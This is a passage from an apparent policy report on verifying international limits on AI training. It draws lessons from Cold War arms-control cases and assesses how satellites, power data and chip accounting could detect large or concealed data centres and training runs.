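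According to SIPRI, Soviet engineers began encrypting telemetry in the mid-1970s, after Moscow learned through espionage how good American satellite monitoring was. The SALT II negotiators could not settle the matter, so the treaty allowed encryption except when it "impedes verification of compliance", and each side could decide what that meant. In January 1984 President Reagan publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the rule. The United States had never ratified SALT II, so the rule had no force in international law.

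According to SIPRI, telemetry caused so much more trouble than photography because it is much easier to hide. Camouflaging a missile field takes elaborate and often unreliable work, but a radio signal encrypted with a suitable key is indecipherable to even the most powerful computer. The work inside a data centre is similarly easy to hide. The episode also gives some support to the feedback loop that Daley describes, because better American monitoring led the Soviet Union to hide more, which left the United States less certain about compliance.

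### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty's negotiators worried that a large radar built to warn of an attack could also guide interceptor missiles. Photographs could not show how a country intended to use a radar, so the negotiators restricted where radars could be built. Article VI allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward. A radar there can detect incoming missiles but is poorly placed to manage a defence of the interior.

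In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge new radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. Construction had begun around 1979, so the violation had gone unnoticed for about four years. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributes the delay to cloud and the long Arctic night. That seems an inadequate explanation for missing a ten-storey building, since the site is only about as far north as Scotland. Analysts may have spent less time looking at the interior, where the treaty banned such radars.

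The Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* argued that it pointed the wrong way for that, and was ideally placed to fill the last gap in Soviet early warning. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted Article VI because it faced inward. Moscow let American visitors tour the site in 1987, but did not admit the violation until October 1989, when Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that a station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid" had openly violated the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports. He implied that the military had misled the country's civilian leaders.

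Although detection was slow, this counts as a success by the standard of adequate verification, because the United States found the radar before the Soviet Union could have broken out of the treaty. American analysts expected the radar to start working in 1987, four years after they found it, and even then the Soviet Union would have needed many more interceptors to defend the country. It never finished the radar, and agreed to tear it down.

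The case also shows that the wording of a rule strongly affects how easily a violation can be proved. Because the treaty regulated where radars were built and which way they faced, a photograph was nearly enough to establish the violation. If it had banned radars "intended for missile defence", the two governments could have argued about Krasnoyarsk indefinitely. The example agreement is more like a rule about intent, because it limits operations rather than buildings.

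### Programmes with little to photograph

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Satellites could photograph the buildings but could not show what the fermenters inside were making. Western governments had suspicions, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, which the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat.

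Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. Ken Alibek, a senior official, moved to the United States in 1992.

Iraq shows that intelligence agencies can miss a real weapons programme or report one that doesn't exist. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons anyway, because the inspection system was designed for declared sites and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. Foreign intelligence agencies had also missed most of the secret programme. Inspectors with much wider powers uncovered it after the war.

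In October 2002, American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake when they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned that November and by March had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway, and found neither the stockpiles nor the active nuclear programme it had expected. As with the missile gap, analysts who had little direct evidence about a hostile and secretive government assumed the worst. They were probably more inclined to do so because they had missed a real programme a decade earlier.

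Iraq is therefore a poor argument for relying on inspectors alone. Before 1991, they did not know about the hidden sites because nobody had told them. Governments responded by strengthening the system, and Baker explains that international nuclear inspectors now follow up on tips from national intelligence agencies about suspected sites. In 2003, however, inspectors in Iraq were closer to the truth than analysts in Washington. Their access let them check specific claims, such as what a building contained.

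### Why later treaties added inspectors

By the mid-1980s, American satellites could detect objects as small as four inches across, but John Tower, the chief US negotiator on long-range nuclear weapons, said that satellites were not enough and that the next treaties would need "some intrusive forms" of verification. The Los Angeles Times explained that new ICBMs were harder to count because they moved around, and that a cruise missile with a conventional warhead looked the same from orbit as one with a nuclear warhead. Counting the missiles in a factory or warehouse also required going inside.

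The limits had changed as well. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A limit of zero is much harder to verify than a limit of a thousand, because every hidden missile is a violation and there are no legal ones to watch. START I, signed in 1991, limited warheads as well as the missiles and bombers that carry them, and a satellite can't see the warheads inside a missile's nose. Gleason concludes more generally that remote sensing may not be able to verify limits on stockpiles, production or anything else a country can keep underground or indoors.

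Under the INF Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They were there to confirm that no truck carried a banned SS-20 missile. Satellites could not do this, because the factory was still legally producing a longer-range missile with a very similar first stage. Soviet inspectors kept watch at a plant in Utah.

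These arrangements required a political change in Moscow as well as a technical need. Soviet officials had long denounced inspections of suspicious sites as espionage, but became much more willing to accept them under Mikhail Gorbachev. The two countries also started with less important weapons. Baker points out that they tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before extending them to long-range ones, and that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

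The combination of satellites, data exchanges and inspectors has a good record. Baker knows of no major failure by the systems that verified INF, START I and New START, the 2010 successor to START I. But a violation that nobody discovered would not appear in that record, and there were few attempts at serious cheating.

In one of those attempts, the United States spent six years deciding how to respond after it suspected Russia of developing a missile banned by the INF Treaty. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. According to Gleason, Washington raised its concerns in May 2013, declared a violation in July 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. Russia denied the charge throughout, and detection did not restore compliance.

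### What better surveillance bought the United States

The United States had better surveillance than the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War. This advantage ended the missile-gap scare, and according to Gleason it gave American policymakers enough confidence by 1968 to negotiate an agreement without on-site inspections. The reassurance probably mattered as much as the ability to catch violations, because an exaggerated estimate of Soviet strength would have made any agreement look like surrender.

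The Soviet Union, however, accepted monitoring from space only when both countries could do it, not when the United States alone could. Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, and Moscow at first called satellite photography illegal too. In July 1962 the Soviet Union successfully tested its own photographic satellite, the Zenit-2, and the following year it quietly dropped its objection. SIPRI thinks this was most likely because Soviet leaders had realised how useful satellites would be to them. Even if the United States could see every Chinese data centre, it would still have to offer Beijing some way to check American ones.

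Good intelligence was also hard to use in public. American officials avoided discussing their satellites, partly so as not to embarrass Moscow, and no president admitted until 1978 that the satellites were photographing the Soviet Union. SIPRI suggests that without this entrenched secrecy, President Carter might have released photographs to win support for SALT II in the Senate. By 1987, outsiders could use commercial satellite images to check for themselves. That April, *Jane's Defence Weekly* printed one that appeared to support the American charge about Krasnoyarsk, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported.

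Surveillance also did not settle how the government should respond to suspected violations. By early 1985 the Reagan administration had accused Moscow of 14 arms-control violations, which it rated from certain to questionable, but had done nothing about any of them. Some Pentagon officials wanted the United States to commit violations of its own to compensate, while the State Department wanted clearer treaty language.

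### What the treaty dataset adds

These cases are famous, which makes them a biased sample. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has assembled a broader one. In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues published an analysis of it that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sorted inspectors into three types: officials of one party inspecting another, staff of a new organisation that the treaty created, and staff borrowed from an existing organisation.

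Under treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases, and international organisations supplied the inspectors in 4.9%. Under treaties with more members, international organisations supplied them in 47.4% of cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two countries can manage mutual inspections fairly easily, but hundreds would find them very hard to coordinate. All ten non-interference clauses and all seven bans on concealment in the dataset come from treaties between two countries.

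This suggests that a US-China agreement would probably use American and Chinese inspectors, if it used any. It could also include a non-interference clause, which has plenty of precedent in agreements of this kind but none in one that also bound Thailand and other countries with large data centres. The figures are weak evidence on whether inspectors are necessary. The dataset contains only agreements that governments reached, so it leaves out failed negotiations such as those for a comprehensive test ban in 1963. Its two-country treaties also come largely from the same pair of countries, so the 95% may reflect American and Soviet habits as much as any general rule.

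A second analysis, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), scored how thorough verification was in 31 agreements from the same database, on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave the most weight to how many verification mechanisms each agreement had and how much access they allowed. START I scored highest, at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8 and INF at 53.7, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores mainly to Washington and Moscow having equal reason to demand strict verification and equal ability to insist on it.

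The scores depend on weights that the team chose, and they measure provisions on paper rather than how well the treaties catch cheats. But if symmetry matters this much, a large American lead in AI would make strict verification harder to negotiate. Even the best verification systems can lapse when relations deteriorate. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

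### Who decides what is adequate

Gleason explains that American policy has never demanded perfect verification. The weaker standard of adequate verification is not purely technical, because experts who agree about what a sensor detects can still disagree about which violations would matter. In 1985 the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, complained that the Carter administration had resolved its earlier concerns by accepting the violations.

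The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) that deciding whether a rival is cooperating is a political problem that better instruments can't remove. In her account, governments agree on verification when the important people at home and abroad want the treaty and believe that workable verification won't cost too much. They fail to agree because verification between adversaries increases the pressure to cheat or spy, and because people who don't want the treaty exploit the real technical difficulties to block it.

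A country can reduce the seismic signal of an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Daley, drawing on Gallagher's work, points out that this was a real possibility, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made evasion easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity secretly. The Reagan administration eventually announced that it did not consider a comprehensive ban a priority even if verification were satisfactory.

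Governments can also cite verification problems to hide their real objections to a treaty. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. According to Gleason, its main concern was that a ban would restrict the space-based missile defences it wanted to build, but it did not want to say so publicly. *Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), similarly concludes that politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology.

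A government would still be reckless to accept a 10% chance of detecting a decisive violation, whatever its voters thought. But a wide range of standards between that and certainty are defensible, and a government that wants a compute agreement will find weaker evidence adequate than one that doesn't. Someone who opposes limits on American AI could truthfully object that satellites might miss a small data centre.

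### Where missiles are a poor guide to AI

Satellites can count missiles, and a silo they miss in spring will still be there in autumn. But once an AI training run ends, the building looks the same as before and the product is a file. A violation discovered late is also harder to correct, because nobody could watch every copy of a model being destroyed. By contrast, when the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, a decade after starting to build it, the Americans could watch it come down.

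The time available to detect a violation is also much shorter. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have barely changed, while AI capabilities change over 6 to 24 months. It took four years to find the Krasnoyarsk radar, six times the eight-month lead that IFP attributes to the United States. Perry World House thinks the speed of AI is overstated as an obstacle, because armed forces take years to absorb a new technology. That is a reasonable point about rules for military use, but it is less reassuring for the example agreement, which restricts training, because a company or an intelligence agency could use a new model within days.

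A single violation may also matter far more under an AI agreement than under a nuclear one. When the Soviet Union signed SALT II, it had about 2,500 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. Ten hidden launchers would have added 0.4% to that force, so American satellites could miss them without endangering anyone. But one hidden training run could produce the most capable model in the world. Daley adds that some Cold War treaties rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, which might not be possible in a race for a lasting monopoly on advanced AI.

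Baker is nevertheless fairly optimistic, and argues that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying limits on AI training would be no worse than those that governments managed with nuclear weapons. But Baker's proposal depends on verification mechanisms built into the chips, and on inspectors who check that they are there and nobody has tampered with them. Its closest precedents are therefore the nuclear agreements that let inspectors in, and the satellite-only treaties of 1972 offer much less support for it.

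## What satellites and power data reveal about data centres

A big AI data centre, like a missile silo, stays in one place. Its chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so it needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of which usually stands outdoors.

### Finding a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group finds and measures AI data centres around the world, using commercial satellite images, permits and company statements. The search often starts with a news story or an announcement. For example, the analysts read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. Satellite images of the county showed a large, freshly cleared area, and closer images showed buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

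Three kinds of equipment together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, which are boxes with fans on top, sit on the roof or beside the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the walls. A substation connects the site to the grid, and in China it is often inside a plain building with cables coming out. A warehouse of similar size has trucks and loading bays instead, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

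Construction is the easiest stage to watch, because clearing land and putting up steel change a wide area. Before the roof goes on, satellite images of the foundations may show how many rows of computers the building will hold. The Federation of American Scientists used satellite images to check a developer's claims about a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling at a site in Tennessee that was supposed to have a gigawatt of capacity.

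In both cases somebody had exaggerated. A state cheating on the example agreement would instead understate what it had, and it is much easier to disprove "this building is finished" than "we have no other buildings". The Federation of American Scientists warns that analysts may be unable to find even very large data centres if they don't already know where to look, because the buildings can be too generic. It describes automated detection as "primarily conceptual". The search area is also large, because a covert project could go almost anywhere that has enough power. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, distance from users matters surprisingly little.

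Intelligence agencies have more analysts than Epoch AI and probably much better images, so a government can do more than the public record suggests. However, the owner of a covert project would not issue press releases and would try to keep it out of the news.

The amount of warning also varies a lot. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to operation. But xAI bought an existing warehouse for its Colossus 2 data centre on 7 March 2025, which is less revealing than clearing a field. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counts 119 cooling units there by 22 August, with a capacity of roughly 200 megawatts. If a violator worked that fast and then needed a month for training, the breakout time would be under seven months.

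### From fans to chips

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its power from its cooling. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to learn how much heat a unit can remove, given the number and size of its fans. The calculation is then

IT power = (capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the power available to the computers. The overhead is there because the cooling also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting. The number of chips follows from

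number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74),

where 1.74 is a typical allowance for each chip's share of the other hardware. If a chip is rated at one kilowatt, for example, a building with 87 megawatts of IT power holds about 50,000 of them.

The method has done well where its estimates could be checked. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit implies about 212. At sites where Epoch AI had some other reference figure, such as a known number of chips, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These comparisons somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the analysts had already adjusted their model to fit the reference data. They expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true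 figure 80% of the time. If they estimate 140 megawatts, the true figure is therefore probably between 100 and 196.

The largest errors come from misreading the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts at first mistook one type of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but a government hiding a data centre might use it anyway.

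Estimating the number of chips from a data centre's power adds another error, because photographs don't show which chips are inside. Analysts usually infer the chip type from who owns the building and what chips that company was buying when the building opened.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, applied this method to a campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone had far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings probably did not contain powerful AI chips. In the other two zones they found four apparently complete buildings with an IT power capacity of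 286 megawatts.

The images also showed which buildings were running. Water vapour hung over at least one cooling tower, and some fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while a satellite photographs it. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* starts with land clearing in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later, and two more were running by August 2026.

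Cottier, a researcher at Epoch AI, and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer that the three working buildings at Horinger contained about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 chips of an older model. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an Nvidia H100. Together the chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in the United States, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

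The wide interval hardly matters for the example agreement. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, Horinger could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 36 days (80 at the bottom of the interval, 21 at the top). Colossus 2 could do it in under three days. Satellite estimates are therefore good enough to show which known sites could break the limit, which is all that a counting rule like the one in SALT II would require.

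The estimate depends heavily on information that China did not try to hide. An official ceremony marked the start of construction, a local government announced the completion of the fourth building, and Huawei's own documents described the servers. Epoch AI also counted only about 76% of the buildings' capacity, the reported share of racks in use in the area. Without this information, analysts would still know that the buildings used a lot of power, but they would know much less about the computers inside.

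Computing capacity per megawatt depends heavily on the type of chip. The site described in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s on 237 megawatts of IT power. Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 on 170 megawatts, so the Google site has about 75% more computing capacity per megawatt. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100. If Huawei had filled the Horinger buildings with smuggled B200s, the buildings would have roughly three times as much computing capacity and look much the same from above.

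Cottier and Bye also searched China's major data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. This suggests that a small team can survey a country's largest AI data centres when they are in the expected places and nobody is hiding them.

### What a forbidden run would look like

A violator can do the same computation quickly at a large site or slowly at a small one. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 40% of its peak of 10^15, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 29 days with 100,000 chips and about 290 days with 10,000. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, as before, the larger site draws 140 megawatts and the smaller one 14.

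Those figures are for the H100, which is now an old chip. SemiAnalysis counted enough cooling at Colossus 2 for about 110,000 newer Nvidia chips of the B200 generation, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. Total power use would be slightly higher. Horinger has about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per Huawei chip, and a whole data centre typically uses about 1.3 times its IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Two kilowatts per chip is therefore a fair round figure for both the Nvidia and Huawei chips.

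| Chip | Chips for a 29-day run | Site power | Chips for a 290-day run | Site power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 140 MW | 10,000 | 14 MW |
| Nvidia B200 | 40,000 | 80 MW | 4,000 | 8 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 132,000 | 260 MW | 13,000 | 26 MW |

The sites for the 29-day run would stand out from most industry. They need large substations and long rows of cooling units, and their power draw is within or above the 50 to 100 megawatt threshold for what the Federation of American Scientists calls "hyperscale" data centres, the kind it considers easiest to see. They are still small compared with the biggest projects. Epoch AI expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in 2028, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

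The sites for the 290-day run would not stand out. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) counted 2,132 data centres operating in the contiguous United States in 2023–24, and an 8-megawatt site could look like many of them. If Chinese analysts searched them all for secret AI work and wrongly flagged 5% of those doing none, the rate assumed in the earlier example, they would have more than a hundred false alarms.

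The table also suggests that China would have a harder search than the United States, because the leader's more efficient chips make its violations harder to see. An American project with B200s would need less than a third of the power of a Chinese project that relied on Huawei's chips.

Going slowly has disadvantages for a developer trying to hide a training run. If training efficiency rises tenfold a year, as IFP reports it may, then by the end of a 290-day run a developer starting afresh could get the same result with about a sixth of the compute. A longer run also leaves more time for an informant to come forward. The extra time helps satellites less, because repeated photographs of an ordinary-looking building are unlikely to reveal much that earlier ones did not.

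### Heat and electricity

Thermal satellites measure the heat a site gives off, so they may be able to show whether equipment hidden inside a building is running. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues considered infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat from a data centre's many chips is hard to mask. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly.

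The evidence for this is still thin. SatVu, which sells thermal images, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that such images often show a data centre starting up days or weeks before any public announcement. Its newest satellite, launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists thinks useful details of buildings would probably be visible at this resolution, but it lists thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research.

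Analysts also cannot tell from heat whether computers are training AI or doing something else, such as mining Bitcoin. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a SatVu image of a Bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. A mine in the town uses 700 megawatts, five times as much as the 100,000 H100s in the example.

Analysts can also estimate a site's size from its power equipment. At xAI's first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, the local utility had published an annotated satellite image that gave the capacity of one planned substation as 150 megawatts. A later image showed another substation of about the same size, which suggested a further 150 megawatts, and the utility's announcements supported this. An analyst looking at a secret site would have no such label for the first substation. A substation's size also shows only how much power it can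 deliver, which may be more than the computers use.

Photographs from an aeroplane showed xAI exceeding a limit at the same site. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but the photographs showed 35. It began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. The Federation of American Scientists thinks satellite images could also have revealed them. That is encouraging for an agreement that limited visible equipment at declared sites, but in this case local people already suspected a problem and knew where to send the plane.

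Electricity records would be more informative than pictures of substations. A training run of 10^26 operations uses about 97 gigawatt-hours with H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, or about 56 with B200s at two kilowatts each. Someone who knew that a site had B200s and had used only 20 gigawatt-hours since it opened could rule out such a run there. If the site had used 200 gigawatt-hours, a run would be possible, but all the electricity might have been used to answer customers' questions.

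Wasil and colleagues called energy monitoring plausible in theory but "unproven in practice". They expected detailed data to be hard to get and thought rough measurements might catch only large violations. A monitor would have to steal grid data or persuade the other state to accept meters. Grid data would also miss a site with its own generators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a government that wanted a hidden power supply could probably build one.

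### What stays invisible

Scher and Thiergart thought it unlikely that satellites could tell AI data centres from other kinds. Horinger shows that this was a little too pessimistic, since analysts used the number of cooling towers to set aside a whole zone of similar buildings. But the method separates densely packed computers from sparsely packed ones, which isn't quite the same as separating AI from other computing. It also works best when the owner has built for efficiency, and a government could instead put its chips in a building designed for ordinary servers and leave much of the space empty.

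Underground data centres are harder still to identify. Intelligence agencies have ways to detect underground construction, but Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that these may not distinguish a data centre from other underground facilities. An underground data centre must still release its heat, though a state with enough money has some choice about where.

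Images also can't show what a known data centre is computing. They can show that its fans are turning, but not how fast, so they give only a rough idea of how hard the computers are working. Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who is using a site, because AI companies rent much of their computing capacity under secret deals. If the United States declared Colossus 2 and promised that it was only serving customers, Chinese satellites could not detect a three-day training run there.

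### Spreading a run over many sites

A violator could avoid building a large site by using distributed training, in which data centres in different places train one model together. In a common version, each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data. The sites regularly exchange and combine their changes to the weights, so that every copy learns from all the data. Doing this after every small step requires very fast connections, but newer methods let the sites exchange changes less often.

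Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres when Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024. They considered splitting a training run on 100,000 H100s among 20 sites, each using about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if this raised the cost by 30%, they thought a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford it. They expected such training to become practical but had not seen a covert run on this scale.

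Newer chips make the sites smaller. The 29-day run needs 40,000 B200s, or 52,000 with an extra 30% to make up for the inefficiency. Split across 20 sites, that is 2,600 per site. Each site would use about five megawatts, and none would perform anywhere near 10^26 operations by itself.

Splitting the run also gives monitors more sites to find. If they had an independent 5% chance of noticing each of 20 sites, they would have a 64% chance of noticing at least one. The chance would be lower if the sites were all disguised in the same way.

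Finding a five-megawatt data centre would prove little, because a site of that size does not violate the example agreement. Monitors would have to show that several sites were working on the same run, as they would for a run split among declared sites. For this they would need intercepted communications or somebody who knew about the project. A compute agreement could instead require states to declare every site with more than, say, 1,000 AI chips. An undeclared site above that threshold would then be a violation in itself, but monitors would have to look for far smaller buildings.

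For these reasons *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. It says the search may work if the sites that matter have more than 50,000 chips. Spreading the work across small sites helps a violator more against satellites than against a count of chips, because 20 small sites together need at least as many chips as one large site.

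### How far to trust the search

Published assessments of satellites seem to disagree. Wasil and colleagues considered NTM a valuable starting point that could plausibly detect large AI facilities. Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of both visual and infrared satellites "High" and thought governments could have them ready in less than a year. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, placed satellite images among the "less robust" supplements to their six main layers of verification. They included the work of national intelligence agencies as one of the six, but described its effectiveness as unclear.

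Most of this disagreement arises because the assessments measure different things. Scher and Thiergart rate a method "High" when no major technical obstacle prevents governments from using it, even if it may not find what they are looking for. They expected the search for secret data centres to be too unreliable to support an agreement by itself. Baker and colleagues were concerned with violations that use thousands of chips for several months. These correspond to the sites of 8 to 26 megawatts in the table above, where satellites are least effective.

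All three assessments rest on earlier literature and expert judgement, and Scher and Thiergart call their ratings quick and preliminary. Neither Epoch AI nor the Federation of American Scientists reports a trial measuring how often analysts missed concealed data centres or raised false alarms. The Federation found no public baseline assessment of what satellite images can and can't do in this field. There are therefore no measured values to replace the 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate assumed earlier.

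The closest available figure for how much a government could find is Epoch AI's estimate of its own coverage. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that it had catalogued 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. A government would find more than that, because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites and most of those it lists are in the United States. But it would find a smaller share of secret sites, because most of the owners in the database were not hiding their sites and many had advertised them.

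A government could get a better figure by testing its analysts on its own territory. It could give them satellite images of a few states or provinces, withhold all news and permits, and compare the data centres they identify with the electricity companies' records. That would show how often they missed ordinary data centres and how often they mistook something else for one. To test whether they could find covert projects, it would also have to build or disguise a few sites, and the results would be only as reliable as the disguises were realistic.

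## How well hidden chips can be counted

A secret data centre needs chips, and only a few factories can make advanced ones. So instead of searching for the building, a verifier can estimate how many AI chips a state has, subtract those at known sites, and treat the remainder as possibly hidden.

### The subtraction

In its simplest form, the calculation is

unaccounted chips = chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped − chips at known sites.

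Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret sites, partly because it works better when a training run is spread across many small buildings. Every advanced chip also comes from one of a handful of factories, so monitors can start by counting chips there, before anyone can hide them. And chips are closer than buildings to what the example agreement limits, since they do the computing.

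The method's weakness is that it estimates the number of hidden chips as a small difference between large numbers. Suppose China has two million AI chips, each as fast as an H100, and American analysts could be wrong about that total by 10%. China could then hide 200,000 chips without anyone noticing. Those chips could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 15 days at the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second each.

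Mistakes about the known sites add to the uncertainty. If analysts count 1.9 million chips at those sites, give or take 5%, and the two errors are independent, the combined error is

√(200,000² + 95,000²) ≈ 221,000.

The analysts would have to report that 100,000 chips were unaccounted for, plus or minus 221,000. China could be complying fully, or it could have hidden ten times as many chips as it needs for a three-month run. Even a 5% error is optimistic if the site counts come from satellites, because a power estimate for one site can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4.

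A register of individual chips does much better. If monitors know the serial number and location of 98.5% of the two million chips, 30,000 are unaccounted for. Those could perform 10^26 operations in about 96 days. The monitors would know that these chips existed and could ask about particular ones, but they would not know whether someone had hidden, lost or thrown them away.

Even 98.5% is not enough to stop a patient violator. To make the forbidden run take at least a year, monitors would have to keep the hidden stock below about 7,900 chips, or 0.4% of two million. Scrapped chips could easily exceed that number. If 3% of the chips failed each year, 60,000 would leave the register, and monitors would need some proof that the owners had destroyed them.

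### What a state can find out alone

The United States can get much of the information it needs to count China's chips without asking China, but its quality varies a lot.

| Input | What it shows | Available without China's help? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chipmakers' sales registers | The first buyer of each chip | Yes | The buyer may be a front |
| Other countries' customs records | Shipments towards China | Mostly | False or vague descriptions |
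| Company and bank records | Who controls a buyer | Partly | Layers of shell companies |
| Chinese procurement records | Who ends up with the chips | Only while China publishes them | They cover few purchases |
| Sales of chipmaking equipment | Roughly how many chips China could make | Mostly, for foreign machines | Unknown failure rates, Chinese-made machines |
| Chinese factories' own records | How many chips China did make | Only by spying | China controls access |

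Sales registers are the best of these. For example, IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that three Chinese firms had placed orders worth more than $16 billion for over 1.3 million H20s, a less powerful Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Those orders would have more than doubled China's stock of H20s, and Washington could know about them before any chips arrived. IFP recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, maintain its ability to track such sales.

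A register tracks a chip only to its first buyer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, the two approved companies had empty offices and unknown addresses. Chips that report their own location would help, although someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

Chips made in China are much harder to count. A factory prints many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and some of them don't work. Its output is therefore

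working chips = wafers × chips per wafer × yield,

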